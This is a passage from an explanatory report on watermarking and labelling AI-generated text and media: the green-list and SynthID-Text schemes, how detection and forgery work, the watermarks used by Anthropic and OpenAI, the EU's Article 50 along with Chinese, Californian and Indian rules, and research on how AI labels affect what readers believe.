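In the simplest version, the model could never use a red token. This was a problem when only one word fit, since "Obama" might be on the red list after "Barack". The softer version multiplies the probability of each green token by a fixed factor, for example 7.4, and then rescales all the probabilities so they add up to 100 percent. If a green word had a 40 percent chance and a red word had the other 60, the green word now has an 83 percent chance. But if "Obama" is red and had a 99.9 percent chance, it still has a chance of more than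 99 percent.

The detector compares the number of green tokens with what chance would produce. Let *T* be the number of tokens, *G* the number of green ones and γ the share of the vocabulary on the green list. The score is

*z* = (*G* − γ*T*) / √(*T*γ(1 − γ)).

Suppose half the vocabulary is green and a text has 200 tokens. A writer who doesn't know the lists should use about 100 green tokens. If the text has 140 green tokens, *z*, the number of standard deviations above the expected count, is 40 divided by √50, or about 5.7. Kirchenbauer and colleagues counted a text as marked if *z* was above 4, which in theory wrongly flags about three unmarked texts in 100,000.

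At that threshold they detected 98.4 percent of marked 200-token passages, and all of those that remained after they set aside the quarter with the most predictable wording. They typically missed passages in which the model had repeated memorised human writing and so had few real choices to make.

The score also depends on the length of the text. If 70 percent of the tokens are green, *z* is 2.8 for 50 tokens, 5.7 for 200 and 11.3 for 800, so doubling the score takes four times as much text. A strong watermark can still be detected in a very short passage. In one 36-token example, with a quarter of the vocabulary green, 9 green tokens would be expected by chance and the passage had 28.

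The theoretical false alarm rate assumes that tokens are independent, which isn't true in repetitive writing. If "Obama" happens to be green after "Barack", a human article that uses the full name thirty times picks up thirty green tokens. Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest counting each repeated phrase only once. *A Resilient and Accessible Distribution-Preserving Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023) reports that the *z* test wrongly flagged 12 of 500 texts at one setting and 56 of 500 at another, both more than the theory allowed. Anyone who relies on such a detector should therefore measure its false alarm rate on real human writing.

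### Tournament sampling

The green-list scheme makes some words more common than the model would have made them. That can affect the writing, and *Watermarking Language Models for Many Adaptive Users* (2024) notes that it also means the mark is not truly undetectable to people without the key. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, designed SynthID-Text to avoid this. Dathathri, See and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*, describe how it chooses each token by a knockout tournament:

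1. Software combines a secret key with the last four tokens to produce a random seed.
2. For each round of the tournament, the seed gives every token in the vocabulary a score of 0 or 1.
3. The software draws candidates from the model's own probabilities. A three-round tournament needs eight, and the same token can appear more than once.
4. The candidates meet in pairs. The one with the higher score for that round goes through, and a coin toss settles ties.
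5. The winner of the last round becomes the next token of the text.

The researchers generally used 30 rounds, which would take more than a billion candidates for each token, but software can calculate the result of each round directly. In the form given by *Simultaneous Inference for Watermark Proportions in LLM-Generated Text* (2026), a token with probability *p* and score *g* goes into the next round with probability *p* × (1 + *g* − *r*), where *r* is the combined probability of all the tokens that scored 1.

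Suppose the model is finishing the sentence "The weather today was cold and", and it assigns a 60 percent chance to "grey" and a 40 percent chance to "overcast". The scores have four equally likely combinations.

| Score of "grey" | Score of "overcast" | Chance of "grey" after one round |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 60% |
| 1 | 1 | 60% |
| 1 | 0 | 84% |
| 0 | 1 | 36% |

The last column still averages 60 percent. The key can push the choice either way at any one point in a text, but over many seeds it favours neither word. Dathathri and colleagues call this non-distortion, and it holds when each match has exactly two competitors. More competitors make the mark stronger but the writing worse.

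To check a text, the detector calculates the same scores and averages them over every token and every round. The average should be about a half for unmarked text and higher for marked text. Some detectors give certain rounds more weight, but *On the Empirical Power of Goodness-of-Fit Tests in Watermark Detection* (2025) reports that the weighting made little difference.

Predictable words carry almost no mark under this scheme either. Suppose the model assigns "Mathematica" a 99 percent chance of being the next word. Even if that word scores 0 and every other word scores 1, its chance after one round is 98 percent.

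### Claude and ChatGPT

Google was the only company with a text watermark in everyday use while the EU was drafting its code of practice on AI-generated content, according to the blogger mvidmar. Others followed when EU rules on marking AI output took effect in August 2026. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) explains that the company adopted a version of SynthID-Text, with its own key, for its chatbot Claude. The watermark applies to Claude's text worldwide because Anthropic had no durable way to limit it to Europe. It contains no information about the user or the conversation.

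*How Claude marks AI-generated content* now lists Anthropic's latest models, and several released before August, among the models whose output is marked. The text also carries the mark when people use Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft, though coverage of older models varies.

OpenAI says it watermarks ChatGPT's text only in the EU, while businesses that build products on its models can turn watermarking on anywhere. Its method, textGrain, prepares several adjusted versions of the model's next-token probabilities that average out to the originals. At each step, a secret key determines which version to use, and the software draws a token from it at random.

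All three companies report that the watermark does not harm the writing. Dathathri and colleagues had the best opportunity to test this, because they could give watermarked answers to a random share of Google's users. Across about 20 million responses, the thumbs-up rates for marked and unmarked answers differed by 0.01 percent and the thumbs-down rates by 0.02 percent, which could easily be chance. People who compared marked and unmarked answers to 3,000 questions side by side saw no difference in quality.

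Daring Fireball's *Anthropic’s ‘Watermark’ Text Adulteration in Claude Is a Perversion of Writing* (2026) objects that a writing tool shouldn't give up any clarity to hide clues about the text's origin. Averages over millions of answers can't rule out harm to a particular sentence, and a careful writer may well care whether it says "grey" or "overcast". But the software would also have picked one of those words at random without a watermark, so we have no reason to expect the marked choice to be worse.

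A stronger objection is that watermarking can reduce variety. Dathathri and colleagues acknowledge that SynthID's usual configuration makes different answers to the same question somewhat more alike. OpenAI says it developed textGrain, rather than using SynthID, so that it could control this trade-off. Someone who asks for ten slogans and picks the best might end up with a slightly worse one, even if the slogans are just as good on average.

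### What escapes and what gets caught

Anthropic says its mark works poorly on short passages. The mark is also sparse in factual writing and computer code, where the model often has only one right choice. OpenAI gives similar warnings, and the EU's code of practice exempts code snippets and anything under 200 tokens (about 150 English words).

Editing weakens the watermark because the editor chooses the new words without the key. In SynthID-Text, the seed depends on the previous four tokens, so changing one word also disrupts the check on the next few.

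Mixing marked text with human writing has a similar effect. If someone pastes our green-list passage of 200 tokens into an article with 800 tokens of human writing, the combined text should have about 540 green tokens, and *z* drops from 5.7 to 2.5. The passage would still stand out if the detector checked it separately. *Simultaneous Inference for Watermark Proportions in LLM-Generated Text* estimates what share of a mixed text carries a mark, which is more informative than a yes or no for the whole article.

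Human writing can also pick up a genuine AI watermark. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* warns that a press office could put one on its own press release just by asking Claude to tidy it. This is more likely the more Claude changes. A detector may well find the mark if Claude rewrites every other sentence, but correcting six commas will probably leave too little to detect.

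Anthropic accepts that the watermark cannot distinguish text Claude wrote from text it heavily edited. Translation is the clearest case. If a nurse writes an incident report in Polish and Claude translates it into English, the mark runs through the whole English version because Claude chose every word, even though every observation is hers. United Nations University's *Provenance, Not Proof* also describes the policy as narrower than suggested by coverage that called it a milestone for transparency.

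An employer who bans generated reports couldn't tell from the watermark whether the nurse broke the rule, but might be able to tell from her Polish draft.

### Pictures and sound

Images have much more room for a watermark than text does. A 1,000 by 1,000 pixel image contains three million colour values, and software can alter many of them slightly without anyone noticing, whereas a 200-token text offers at most 200 choices. SynthID puts its signal in the pixels, so unlike a C2PA record, it can survive a screenshot.

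Such marks have spread quickly. In July 2025, a table in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Watermarking* (2025) listed only removable metadata for ChatGPT's images and no marking for some companies. In May 2026, OpenAI began adding SynthID to its images through a partnership with Google, and in July it did the same for audio, according to its *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026). Google also marks video from its Veo 3 model, and mvidmar puts the number of items with SynthID at over 10 billion.

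OpenAI warns that heavy cropping or compression can make these marks undetectable too, and that its audio check works best on clips of 10 to 60 seconds. If the check finds nothing, the company draws no conclusion about where the file came from.

A watermark also carries less information than a signed record. If someone uses an AI tool to remove a speck of dust from a genuine photograph, a signed record can list that edit, but a watermark would indicate only that the tool had processed the picture. OpenAI cautions that its signals alone don't show how much a tool changed.

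### How well the marks hold up

*OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026) reports OpenAI's figures on robustness. With false alarms set at 1 percent, the detector caught about 80 percent of 200-token passages, but 17 percent once a quarter of the words had changed. Kirchenbauer and colleagues calculated in 2023 that someone would need to change about a quarter or more of a long text to remove a strict green-list mark, even if they knew the lists. That much editing is usually enough to remove a gentler mark from a short text.

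OpenAI also tested the mark in all 24 official EU languages, again at a 1 percent false alarm rate. Before the company strengthened the mark in the weaker languages, the detection rate ranged from 42.2 percent in Romanian to 69.0 percent in Spanish. None of these reaches the 80 percent in Rijo's report, so the result evidently depends a good deal on which texts the testers use. Dathathri and colleagues found that SynthID-Text performed consistently across languages.

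Better design can make a mark last longer, but there is a general argument that no mark can survive every determined attacker. It applies when a text or picture has many equally good versions and the attacker can recognise a good one. Only a small share of those versions can carry the mark, because otherwise ordinary human work would set off the detector all the time. Most good versions are therefore unmarked, and an attacker with enough skill, time and computing power can eventually reach one.

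This argument doesn't quantify the effort needed to remove a watermark, so it doesn't make watermarks useless. A watermark that takes an hour to remove will still catch people who won't spend an hour. The argument is also weaker for texts that have few good versions, but those texts are hard to watermark anyway. Anthropic adds that if someone replaces every word, it is arguable whether the result is still AI-generated.

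Forging a watermark may do more harm than removing one. Removal puts readers back where they were before watermarks existed, but someone who forges a watermark onto a whistleblower's memo gives her employer a reason to dismiss it as machine-made, and she then has to prove that she wrote it. Dathathri and colleagues list the theft and forging of watermarks among the weaknesses that researchers are still working on. In a study of text marking, the European Commission (May 2026) counted resistance to forgery as part of reliability and described existing techniques as promising.

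Making a watermark more robust to editing can make it easier to pass off altered text as a model's original output. If somebody changes "safe" to "unsafe" in an answer about medicine, a watermark that survives light editing remains, and the altered answer still appears to come from the company's model. *Tracing Provenance and Detecting Tampering with Complementary LLM Watermarks* (2026) proposes combining two watermarks, one to trace where a text came from and the other to reveal tampering.

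### Models that add no mark

Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers a model learned during training, so that anyone can run the model on their own computer. Raschka, who writes books on building language models, explains that a watermark like Claude's is part of the software that picks each token, not part of the model. Whoever runs an open-weight model also runs that software, so they decide whether to watermark the text. Dathathri and colleagues accept that enforcing watermarking on such models would be difficult.

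People with something to hide have the most reason to switch to a model that adds no watermark. Suppose students generate 100 essays, 70 of them with services that add a watermark, and a detector catches 80 percent of marked essays. It finds 56. If 30 of those 70 essays were instead generated with a model that adds no watermark, the detector would find only 32, even though it still catches 80 percent of marked essays. Companies that mark their text could also lose customers to those that don't.

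Marking only some generated text could also make the unmarked text look more trustworthy than it is. If Elizabeth's officers had stamped only the bad coins that people chose to bring them, shoppers might have mistaken an unstamped bad coin for a good one.

### Detectors that need no watermark

Other detectors look for stylistic habits, so they can be used on text from any model, watermarked or not. Anthropic says these detectors pick up on certain phrases, and words such as "quietly", that AI models use especially often. The detection company Pangram sells such software, and Axios reports that the newsletter company Substack has built it into its platform.

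Accuracy varies with the detector and the text. Judging whole sites instead of single articles gave He and Govindan far fewer false alarms than Graphite had, but a teacher with one essay can't do that. Dathathri and colleagues point out that developers have to keep retraining these detectors to maintain accuracy, because the differences between human and machine writing that they depend on may shrink as models improve.

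The same researchers warn that false alarms may be more common for some groups, such as people writing in a second language. The overall false-alarm rate can hide this difference. Suppose 1,000 students all write their own essays, 200 of them in a second language. If a detector wrongly flags 3 percent of those 200 and 0.5 percent of the others, it flags six second-language writers and four other students. The overall rate is 1 percent, but the second-language writers, a fifth of the students, receive 60 percent of the false alarms.

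Testing a second essay may not clear a falsely accused student, because a natural style that set off the detector once will probably do so again. A watermark is fairer in this respect. Its false alarms depend on how the student's words happen to line up with a secret key, so a different essay is close to an independent test. The blogger Goedecke similarly points out that a person is much more likely to write like Claude by accident than to reproduce its watermark.

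### How often a flag is wrong

Even if a detector has a low rate of false alarms, a large share of its flags can be wrong when the base rate, the share of texts that are generated, is low. Suppose somebody runs a detector on 10,000 texts, and it catches 95 percent of the generated ones and wrongly flags 1 percent of the human ones.

| Generated texts in the pile | Generated texts flagged | Human texts flagged | Share of flags that are wrong |
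|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 (half) | 4,750 | 50 | 1% |
| 1,000 (one in ten) | 950 | 90 | 9% |
| 100 (one in a hundred) | 95 | 99 | 51% |

Every row uses the same detector. Its flags are nearly always right on a site full of generated articles, but about half would be false in a class where almost everyone writes their own essays.

A detector's flags also become less reliable when it misses more generated texts. If one text in ten is generated and the detector catches 80 percent of those, as OpenAI's did with unedited passages, about 10 percent of its flags are wrong. If writers have changed a quarter of the words and it catches only 17 percent, about 35 percent of its flags are wrong, because it makes fewer correct flags but just as many false ones.

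One remedy is a stricter threshold. If the green-list test really had only three false alarms in 100,000, fewer than 1 percent of its flags would be wrong, even if only one text in a hundred were generated. But a stricter threshold would also miss more texts with weak marks.

Another is to let the detector leave doubtful texts undecided, which for a teacher is better than a wrong answer. Dathathri and colleagues used this method to reach the same 95 percent detection rate and 1 percent false alarm rate as in the table, but those rates apply only to the texts the detector classified.

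The way a detector calculates its score can matter in a dispute. SynthID-Text can use a detector trained on examples of marked and unmarked text. *TextSeal* (2026), which presents a rival watermark, uses a plain *z* score instead, partly because a trained detector depends on the examples it learned from. Another reason is that a false alarm in a legal case can amount to a wrongful accusation, so a court would need to know how often false alarms occur.

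### Who can check

Detecting the text watermarks in Claude and ChatGPT requires the same secret key that guided the choice of words, so a company that published its key would also give forgers what they need. Digital signatures avoid this problem because anyone can check one without being able to make one. Stellman (2026), in *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)*, observes that most people can't test for Claude's mark and that AI companies guard their detectors and keys closely.

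| Check | Who can use it |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's check for images, audio and PDFs | Anyone |
| OpenAI's text detector | Approved research and academic institutions |
| Claude's check for signed files | Anyone |
| Claude's text detector | Approved regulators, police, media, fact-checkers, researchers, educational bodies and EU civil society groups; businesses that must check their own Claude text |
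| Detectors based on style | Mostly anyone, on the seller's terms |

A newspaper that receives a suspicious letter could therefore apply to have it checked for Claude's mark, but not for ChatGPT's. In *Our approach to EU text provenance rules*, OpenAI says it is starting with researchers because text watermarking is an early technology with significant limitations.

A company can keep its key secret and still let the public submit texts for it to check. OpenAI already does this for images. But forgers could use an unlimited public service to test whether their attempts had worked. Limiting the number of checks would slow them down without hindering a reader who wants to check one suspicious letter. Goedecke expects the EU rules to eventually require free checks for the public.

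Even then, the reader would have to check with each company separately, since Claude's detector detects only Claude's mark. If ten companies each ran a detector with a 1 percent false alarm rate, and the errors were independent, a letter written by a person would have almost a 10 percent chance of setting off at least one. One criterion in the European Commission's study was a single check that works for every company's marks. That check would need a stricter threshold for each mark to keep its overall false alarm rate at 1 percent.

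Keeping a watermark test secret most harms people who deny an accusation. A trader who doubted a moneychanger could have the coin weighed again on other scales, but a student accused because of a watermark can't have an independent expert repeat the test unless the company agrees. Her notes and earlier drafts may be the only evidence she can produce herself.

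## Laws that require labels, and what labels do to readers

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires most companies that offer AI generators in the EU to mark what their systems produce. It also requires some organisations that publish this output to tell readers that it is AI-generated. Both duties began to apply on 2 August 2026.

The law gives one of the two duties to providers, which develop AI systems and offer them under their own names, and the other to deployers, which use AI systems for professional purposes. OpenAI is a provider, and a newspaper that drafts an article with ChatGPT is a deployer. Someone who makes a fake video of a footballer purely to amuse friends is neither, and doesn't have to label it.

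### The provider's mark

A provider must make sure that software can recognise its system's text, images, audio and video as generated or altered by AI. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), a mark must come with a means of detecting it. As far as the technology allows, the marks must be effective, reliable, robust against alteration and interoperable (one company's tools must work with another's). The guidelines are not binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the law means.

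Providers don't have to mark standard editing or changes that don't alter the substance of the original. The Commission's examples include correcting grammar, reducing noise, translating a text and removing dust spots from a photograph. Providers must mark summaries, rewrites that change a text's style and meaning, and edits that add or remove people in a way that changes what a picture shows.

On this reading, a company whose tool removed a speck of dust from the photograph of an official taking cash would not have to mark the picture. Without a mark, the official's friend would have no misleading AI label to point to. But the exemption doesn't forbid a mark, and a company may find it simpler to mark everything.

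### The deployer's label

A deployer who publishes a deepfake must say that AI generated or altered it. The notice must be visible or audible without special software, so the deployer can't rely on the provider's hidden mark.

The legal definition of a deepfake is wider than the everyday one. It covers objects, places and events as well as people, and the Commission includes things that don't exist but plausibly could. A realistic avatar of a chief executive congratulating the staff counts, even if nobody meant to deceive them, but a sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower does not. Films, satire and other plainly creative works still need a notice, but it can be discreet enough not to spoil them.

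The rule for text is much narrower. A deployer must label AI text only if it is published to inform the public about a matter of public interest, such as politics, health or consumer safety. The rule covers a meteorological institute's AI-written storm warning, but not novels or most product descriptions.

Even then, no label is required if a person has reviewed the text and somebody takes editorial responsibility for publishing it. The Commission expects the reviewer to examine the substance, and at least to check the facts. Running a spellchecker or approving the text without examining it doesn't count. If AI rewrites part of the text after the editor has approved it, the exemption no longer applies.

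The local news site in our earlier example put a notice above its AI-written weather bulletin. If an editor checked each bulletin against the station readings and the publisher took responsibility for it, the site could lawfully remove the notice.

If someone cuts the mayor's sentence short with an ordinary video editor, Article 50 doesn't apply, because no AI is involved. Another EU law, the Digital Services Act, may cover the clip. Among the steps the largest platforms can take to reduce risks, it lists prominently marking deceptive recordings, whatever software people used to make them.

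Platforms that only carry other people's posts have no duties under Article 50. The Commission encourages them to preserve providers' marks, but a platform that strips the record from every upload doesn't break this rule.

### A proofread email and a generated article

In August 2026 the journalist Stan (2026), in *An AI-written article needs no label. Your proofread email gets one*, pointed out that Anthropic watermarks Claude's text even when Claude has only corrected a draft, although the EU exempts grammar correction. Yet a newspaper can publish an entirely AI-written article with no visible label if an editor has reviewed it.

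Applying the Commission's guidelines to five documents shows how the two duties come apart.

| Document | Must the provider mark it? | Must the publisher label it? |
|---|---|---|
| A private email with its grammar corrected by AI | No | No |
| An AI-written novel | Yes | No |
| An AI-written report on a town council, checked by a responsible editor | Yes | No |
| The same report, published unchecked | Yes | Yes |
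| An unchecked AI translation of a human reporter's article on the council | No | Probably |

The last row is the least certain. The Commission lists translation among the minor changes that need no mark, but it also gives a human-reviewed translation as an example of text exempt from the labelling duty because of the review. That exemption would be unnecessary if translations never needed a label, so a publisher might have to label a text that the provider didn't have to mark.

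Stan's headline overstates the problem with the email. According to DesignRush, a trade news site, Anthropic responded that proofreading usually leaves too few of Claude's own word choices to carry the watermark. A translated email, like the nurse's translated report, is a better example, because the law doesn't require a mark on it but a detector could well find one.

The hidden mark and the visible label serve different purposes, so the article is less odd than it sounds. The mark is evidence that an AI system produced the words, while the label on a text means, in effect, that nobody has taken responsibility for checking it.

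But readers can't see whether the editor properly reviewed an article. The Commission wants publishers to make it easy to find the name and contact details of whoever holds editorial responsibility, but publishers don't have to disclose that an article began as an AI draft. They also have a reason to avoid the label. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) reports that Walter Pasquarelli of the University of Cambridge said people engage much less with media once they know AI generated it. A publisher who expects to lose readers could claim editorial review even if its editor approves fifty articles an hour.

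Regulators can ask deployers about their labelling practices, and the law firm Barnes & Thornburg advises its clients to document their reviews. These records would help expose an editor who approved fifty articles in an hour, but they would be less useful for catching one who spent ten minutes on each and missed the errors.

### Who signed the Code

The Commission published a voluntary Code of Practice on 10 June 2026 to help companies show that they comply. It has one section for providers and one for deployers. Providers who sign agree to use more than one kind of mark, including digitally signed metadata, as Cuatrecasas' *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) explains.

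At the start of August, 82 organisations had signed the providers' section and 152 the deployers' section, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic starts marking all of Claude's output worldwide*. By September, the European Commission listed 95 signatories for the providers' section and 192 for the deployers'. The providers include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Google said it was joining to support responsible use of AI in Europe (Massin, 2026, *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice*), though PPC Land describes parts of its statement as openly critical of the rules.

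The September list did not include Amazon, Apple, Midjourney, xAI, Alibaba, ByteDance or DeepSeek. The deployers' list includes Lufthansa, Bulgari, the National Bank of Romania and several Lithuanian and Greek news sites, but few of Europe's best-known newspapers.

A company can stay out of the Code and still comply with Article 50, which applies whether or not it signs. Google names Apple among the companies it works with on SynthID. Companies that haven't signed must show by other means that they comply. The Commission suggests that they compare their own measures with the Code's, and warns that they may receive more requests for information. For companies that have signed, regulators will focus on whether they keep to the Code, and may count that in their favour when setting a fine.

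The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so a large company with a turnover of €1 billion could be fined up to €30 million. Small and medium-sized companies face the lower of the two amounts, so one with a turnover of €10 million could be fined at most €300,000.

### The state of compliance

Generators already on the EU market before 2 August 2026 had until 2 December to start marking their output. That grace period has ended (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*), and the marking duty has been in full force only since then. The extra time did not apply to publishers' labelling duties, so they had to label deepfakes and unreviewed public-interest text from 2 August.

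Old material is mostly exempt, so nobody has to go back and label a deepfake made before that date. But an article that AI wrote in July needs a label if a publisher releases it in September without checking it.

Much of the technical work is done. Most of the files that Rijsbosch and colleagues generated in September carried detectable signals. But Anthropic warns that text from six of its older models may not reliably carry the watermark if a developer changes certain settings for how the model picks words.

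Access to detectors is a bigger gap. Under the Commission's guidelines, providers must make detection available to the people who may come across the content. Anthropic and OpenAI offer their text detectors only to approved organisations, and Anthropic describes its arrangement as consistent with its commitments under the Code. If the guidelines are right, limiting access like this can be at most a temporary solution, because they let a provider rely on its own detector only until a common one is available.

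Ball (2026), in *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark*, calls the result machine-only transparency. A provider can mark an image exactly as the law requires, but a person who receives it in a group chat will learn nothing from the mark. Her complaint is fair for text but partly wrong for images, since OpenAI lets anyone check an image for its marks.

National authorities enforce most of Article 50. The Commission's AI Office handles systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, such as ChatGPT and Claude. Anyone may complain to a regulator. In August, The Next Web wrote that enforcement was only beginning and that the responsible bodies were still building capacity.

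### China, California and India

Three other jurisdictions ask more of platforms than Article 50 does.

| | Who must mark content | What people must be able to see | What platforms must do | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Providers of AI systems | A label on deepfakes and unreviewed public-interest text | Nothing under Article 50 | Up to €15 million or 3 percent of turnover |
| China | Providers of AI services | A label on text, audio, images and video that could confuse the public | Look for marks and add a label | Set by other laws |
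| California | Providers with over a million monthly users | A label if the user chooses one | From 2027, show provenance data and not knowingly strip it | $5,000 per violation per day |
| India | Services that let people create or alter synthetic media | A prominent label on realistic audio and video | On large platforms, ask users, check their answers and label | Loss of legal protection for users' posts |

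China's Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content took effect on 1 September 2025. Providers must add a visible or audible label where the public could be confused, and must put a hidden label in the file's metadata. A user can ask for a copy without the visible label, but the provider must first explain that the user is responsible for labelling it. The provider must also keep a record of the request for at least six months.

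Chinese platforms must check uploads for the hidden label. If they find it, they must tell viewers that the content is AI-generated. If they don't find it but the uploader declares that AI made the content, they must label the content as possibly AI-generated. If there is no hidden label or declaration but the platform finds other signs of AI, it must label the content as suspected AI-generated.

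This gives viewers more information than a plain yes or no because it distinguishes a recorded fact from a guess. But a platform can attach the third notice to human work. Where generated posts are rare, even a good detector's flags are often wrong, so the platform could cast suspicion on many innocent users.

China has also enforced its labelling rules the most visibly. In February 2026 its internet regulator announced that it had acted against more than 13,000 accounts in a campaign over unlabelled AI content. That indicates effort, but nobody can tell how well the rules work without knowing how many accounts broke them.

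Legislators postponed the California AI Transparency Act, and it took effect in the same week as Article 50. It covers images, video and audio but not text, as Barnes & Thornburg explain, so it wasn't the reason for Claude's watermark. Providers must put hidden information in the files their systems generate, offer users a visible label and give the public a free tool for detecting their content. The amended law adds duties for large platforms from January 2027. From January 2028, makers of new cameras and phones must give users the option of recording where a picture came from. If the law works as intended, it will help people recognise genuine photographs as well as generated ones.

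India's amended rules for online services, in effect since 20 February 2026, cover realistic synthetic audio and video but exempt routine editing. The government's first draft would have required a label to cover at least a tenth of a picture, but the final version only requires the label to be prominent. Platforms with more than five million registered users in India must ask people whether their uploads are synthetic, check the answers by technical means and label the uploads that are.

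A platform that breaks India's rules can lose its protection from liability for what its users post, which could cost it far more than a fixed fine. The platform therefore has a reason to label or remove anything doubtful, since a photographer whose work is wrongly labelled can't threaten it with a comparable loss.

### What an AI label does to belief

The laws are based on the assumption that people will judge content better if they know AI made it. The experimental evidence for this is mixed. Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, ran two experiments with 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. An AI label made people rate headlines as less accurate and made them less willing to share them, whether the headline was true or false and whether a person or an AI model had written it. The effect was about a third as large as that of labelling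 a headline as false.

Labelling headlines as AI-generated, like some warnings about deepfakes, makes people more cautious but no better at telling true from false. The extra caution is reasonable only if labelled headlines are false more often than others.

Altay and Gilardi also found that people marked the headlines down because they assumed AI had written them entirely, with no human supervision. For text labeled under Article 50, the assumption about supervision would be roughly right, since a publisher who has properly reviewed an article doesn't have to label it. It would be wrong for a documentary that carefully recreates a historical speech, because deepfakes must be labeled even after human review.

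Labels seem to matter less when people have an argument to consider. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 1,601 Americans read an AI-written message about a public policy. Some were told that an expert AI model had written it, some were told that a human expert had, and the rest saw no label. The messages moved opinion by 9.74 percentage points on average. Nearly 95 percent of those who saw a label believed it, but the labels made no significant difference to how far people changed their minds, how accurate they thought the message was or whether they would share it.

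The two results are compatible, because a headline gives readers little to judge besides its source, whereas a policy message contains reasons they can weigh for themselves. The word "expert" may also have made the AI label in the second experiment more reassuring. Either way, a campaign that floods voters with persuasive AI messages could obey a labelling law and lose little of its influence.

Warnings about deepfakes have a similar weakness. In *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (2026), Clark and Lewandowsky ran three experiments with fewer than 700 people in all. Participants watched a deepfake in which someone appeared to confess to wrongdoing. Many still relied on the video when judging that person's guilt, even after a specific warning that it was fake, including people who believed the warning. A label may therefore fail to protect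 the reputation of the person in the video, which is one of the main reasons for requiring labels.

### What a missing label does

If some AI content carries a label, people may assume that unlabeled content is genuine. The best-known evidence for such an effect concerns warnings about falsehood. In *The Implied Truth Effect* (2020), Pennycook, Bear and colleagues put warnings on some false headlines but not others. Among 5,271 participants, the warnings modestly lowered belief in the headlines that carried them. People who saw these warnings also judged the headlines without them to be more accurate than people who saw no warnings did.

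A second experiment, with 1,568 people, found the same pattern in decisions about sharing. The effect disappeared, and slightly reversed, when the researchers also marked some true headlines as verified. People could then see that nobody had checked the unmarked headlines.

We should be careful about applying this to AI labels, because "AI-generated" doesn't mean "false". But a missing label could still mislead. Suppose a feed contains 900 genuine pictures, 80 harmless generated ones and 20 generated to deceive. The platform labels 60 of the harmless ones but only one of the deceptive ones, because people who want to deceive remove the marks.

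Of the 939 pictures without a label, 39 are generated, so the chance that an unlabelled picture is generated has fallen from 10 percent to about 4 percent. But 19 of the 939 are deceptive, which is about 2 percent, the same as in the whole feed before labelling. A viewer who thinks an unlabelled picture is less likely to be deceptive is therefore wrong, even though it is less likely to be generated.

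### Whether provenance displays help

A provenance display can tell viewers more than an AI label can, for example that somebody combined two photographs. Feng, Ritchie and colleagues (2023), in *Examining the Impact of Provenance-Enabled Media on Trust and Accuracy Perceptions*, showed 595 people in the United States and Britain a social media feed with provenance information alongside pictures and videos. This information often made them doubt deceptive items, especially when it revealed that someone had combined several images.

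The record could also mislead people. When it was incomplete or invalid, some people stopped believing honest media because they confused the reliability of the record with the reliability of the picture. But a record can fail for innocent reasons, as the one on the Arizona image did.

The displays improved viewers' judgement when they showed a specific, relevant fact, and harmed it when they reported a technical fault that viewers couldn't interpret. The experiment is from 2023, when few people had seen such a display, and familiarity may have reduced the confusion since. Its results still support the proposal by Young and colleagues to show the public only high-confidence findings.

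### The objection that labels stigmatise

Masnick (2026) objects in *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI* that a label showing only that somebody used AI doesn't distinguish between very different uses. A disabled person who dictates an email and has AI tidy it gets the same label as someone who generates fake testimonials, and so does a researcher who writes in a second language and has AI improve her English. If readers think less of anything marked as AI, other people's abuses will harm those who have legitimate reasons to use it.

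*The transparency dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) provides good evidence of such a penalty. In its 13 experiments, people trusted others less after learning that they had used AI for their work. Students' trust in a professor was about 16 percent lower when the professor disclosed using AI for grading. People were trusted even less when somebody else exposed their use of AI. A hidden watermark makes exposure more likely, so the researcher has a stronger reason to disclose help that the EU's lawmakers thought too minor to mark.

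Human writing can also be labeled as AI-generated, by mistake or out of malice. A United Nations University article describes an attack by researchers at ETH Zurich, who learned enough from a watermarked model's answers to forge its watermark on human writing more than 80 percent of the time, for under $50. They attacked earlier watermarking schemes, not Claude's. According to the same article, a professor or hiring manager is unlikely to read Anthropic's warnings before acting on a detection result.

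Defenders can answer that the law requires much less than its critics fear. Article 50 requires no visible label on a private email, a job application or an ordinary advertisement. The Commission exempts grammar correction and tools that only help disabled people express their own words. It also says providers shouldn't process information about who created the content when they mark it. The human rights group WITNESS shares Masnick's worries about privacy but generally supports transparency rules.

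This exemption addresses the complaint about visible labels better than the complaint about watermarks. The researcher doesn't have to label her polished article, but it may still contain a mark that an approved university could detect. The exemption protects her only if the company can avoid marking her text, or if the university knows that a mark doesn't prove AI wrote the article.

The other half of the objection is that an AI label doesn't show whether the content is true. The storm warning may be right whether or not AI wrote it, and a careless reporter can get the forecast wrong without using AI. Defenders of labels don't dispute this. According to the Commission, marking is meant to let people distinguish AI content and verify its origin, so that they can make informed decisions about it.

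A label that discloses origin is more useful for some content than for others. Someone listening to a cloned voice mainly needs to know its origin, while someone reading an explanation of how vaccines work has more use for its sources than for the name of the program that drafted it. The case for compulsory labels is therefore much stronger for deepfakes than for text, and the EU's narrow rule for text seems about right, provided editors do the checking it relies on.

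More specific labels might reduce the stigma. Readers who see "AI-generated" may assume that nobody supervised the work, which a label such as "AI translated this article and an editor checked it" could correct. Toff and Simon (2023), in *"Or They Could Just Not Use It?"*, tested one way of adding detail in an experiment with 1,483 Americans. People trusted a news organisation less when its articles carried an AI label, although they rated the articles no less accurate or fair. Listing the sources behind each article counteracted the loss of trust.

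## Ways to move to a verified standard

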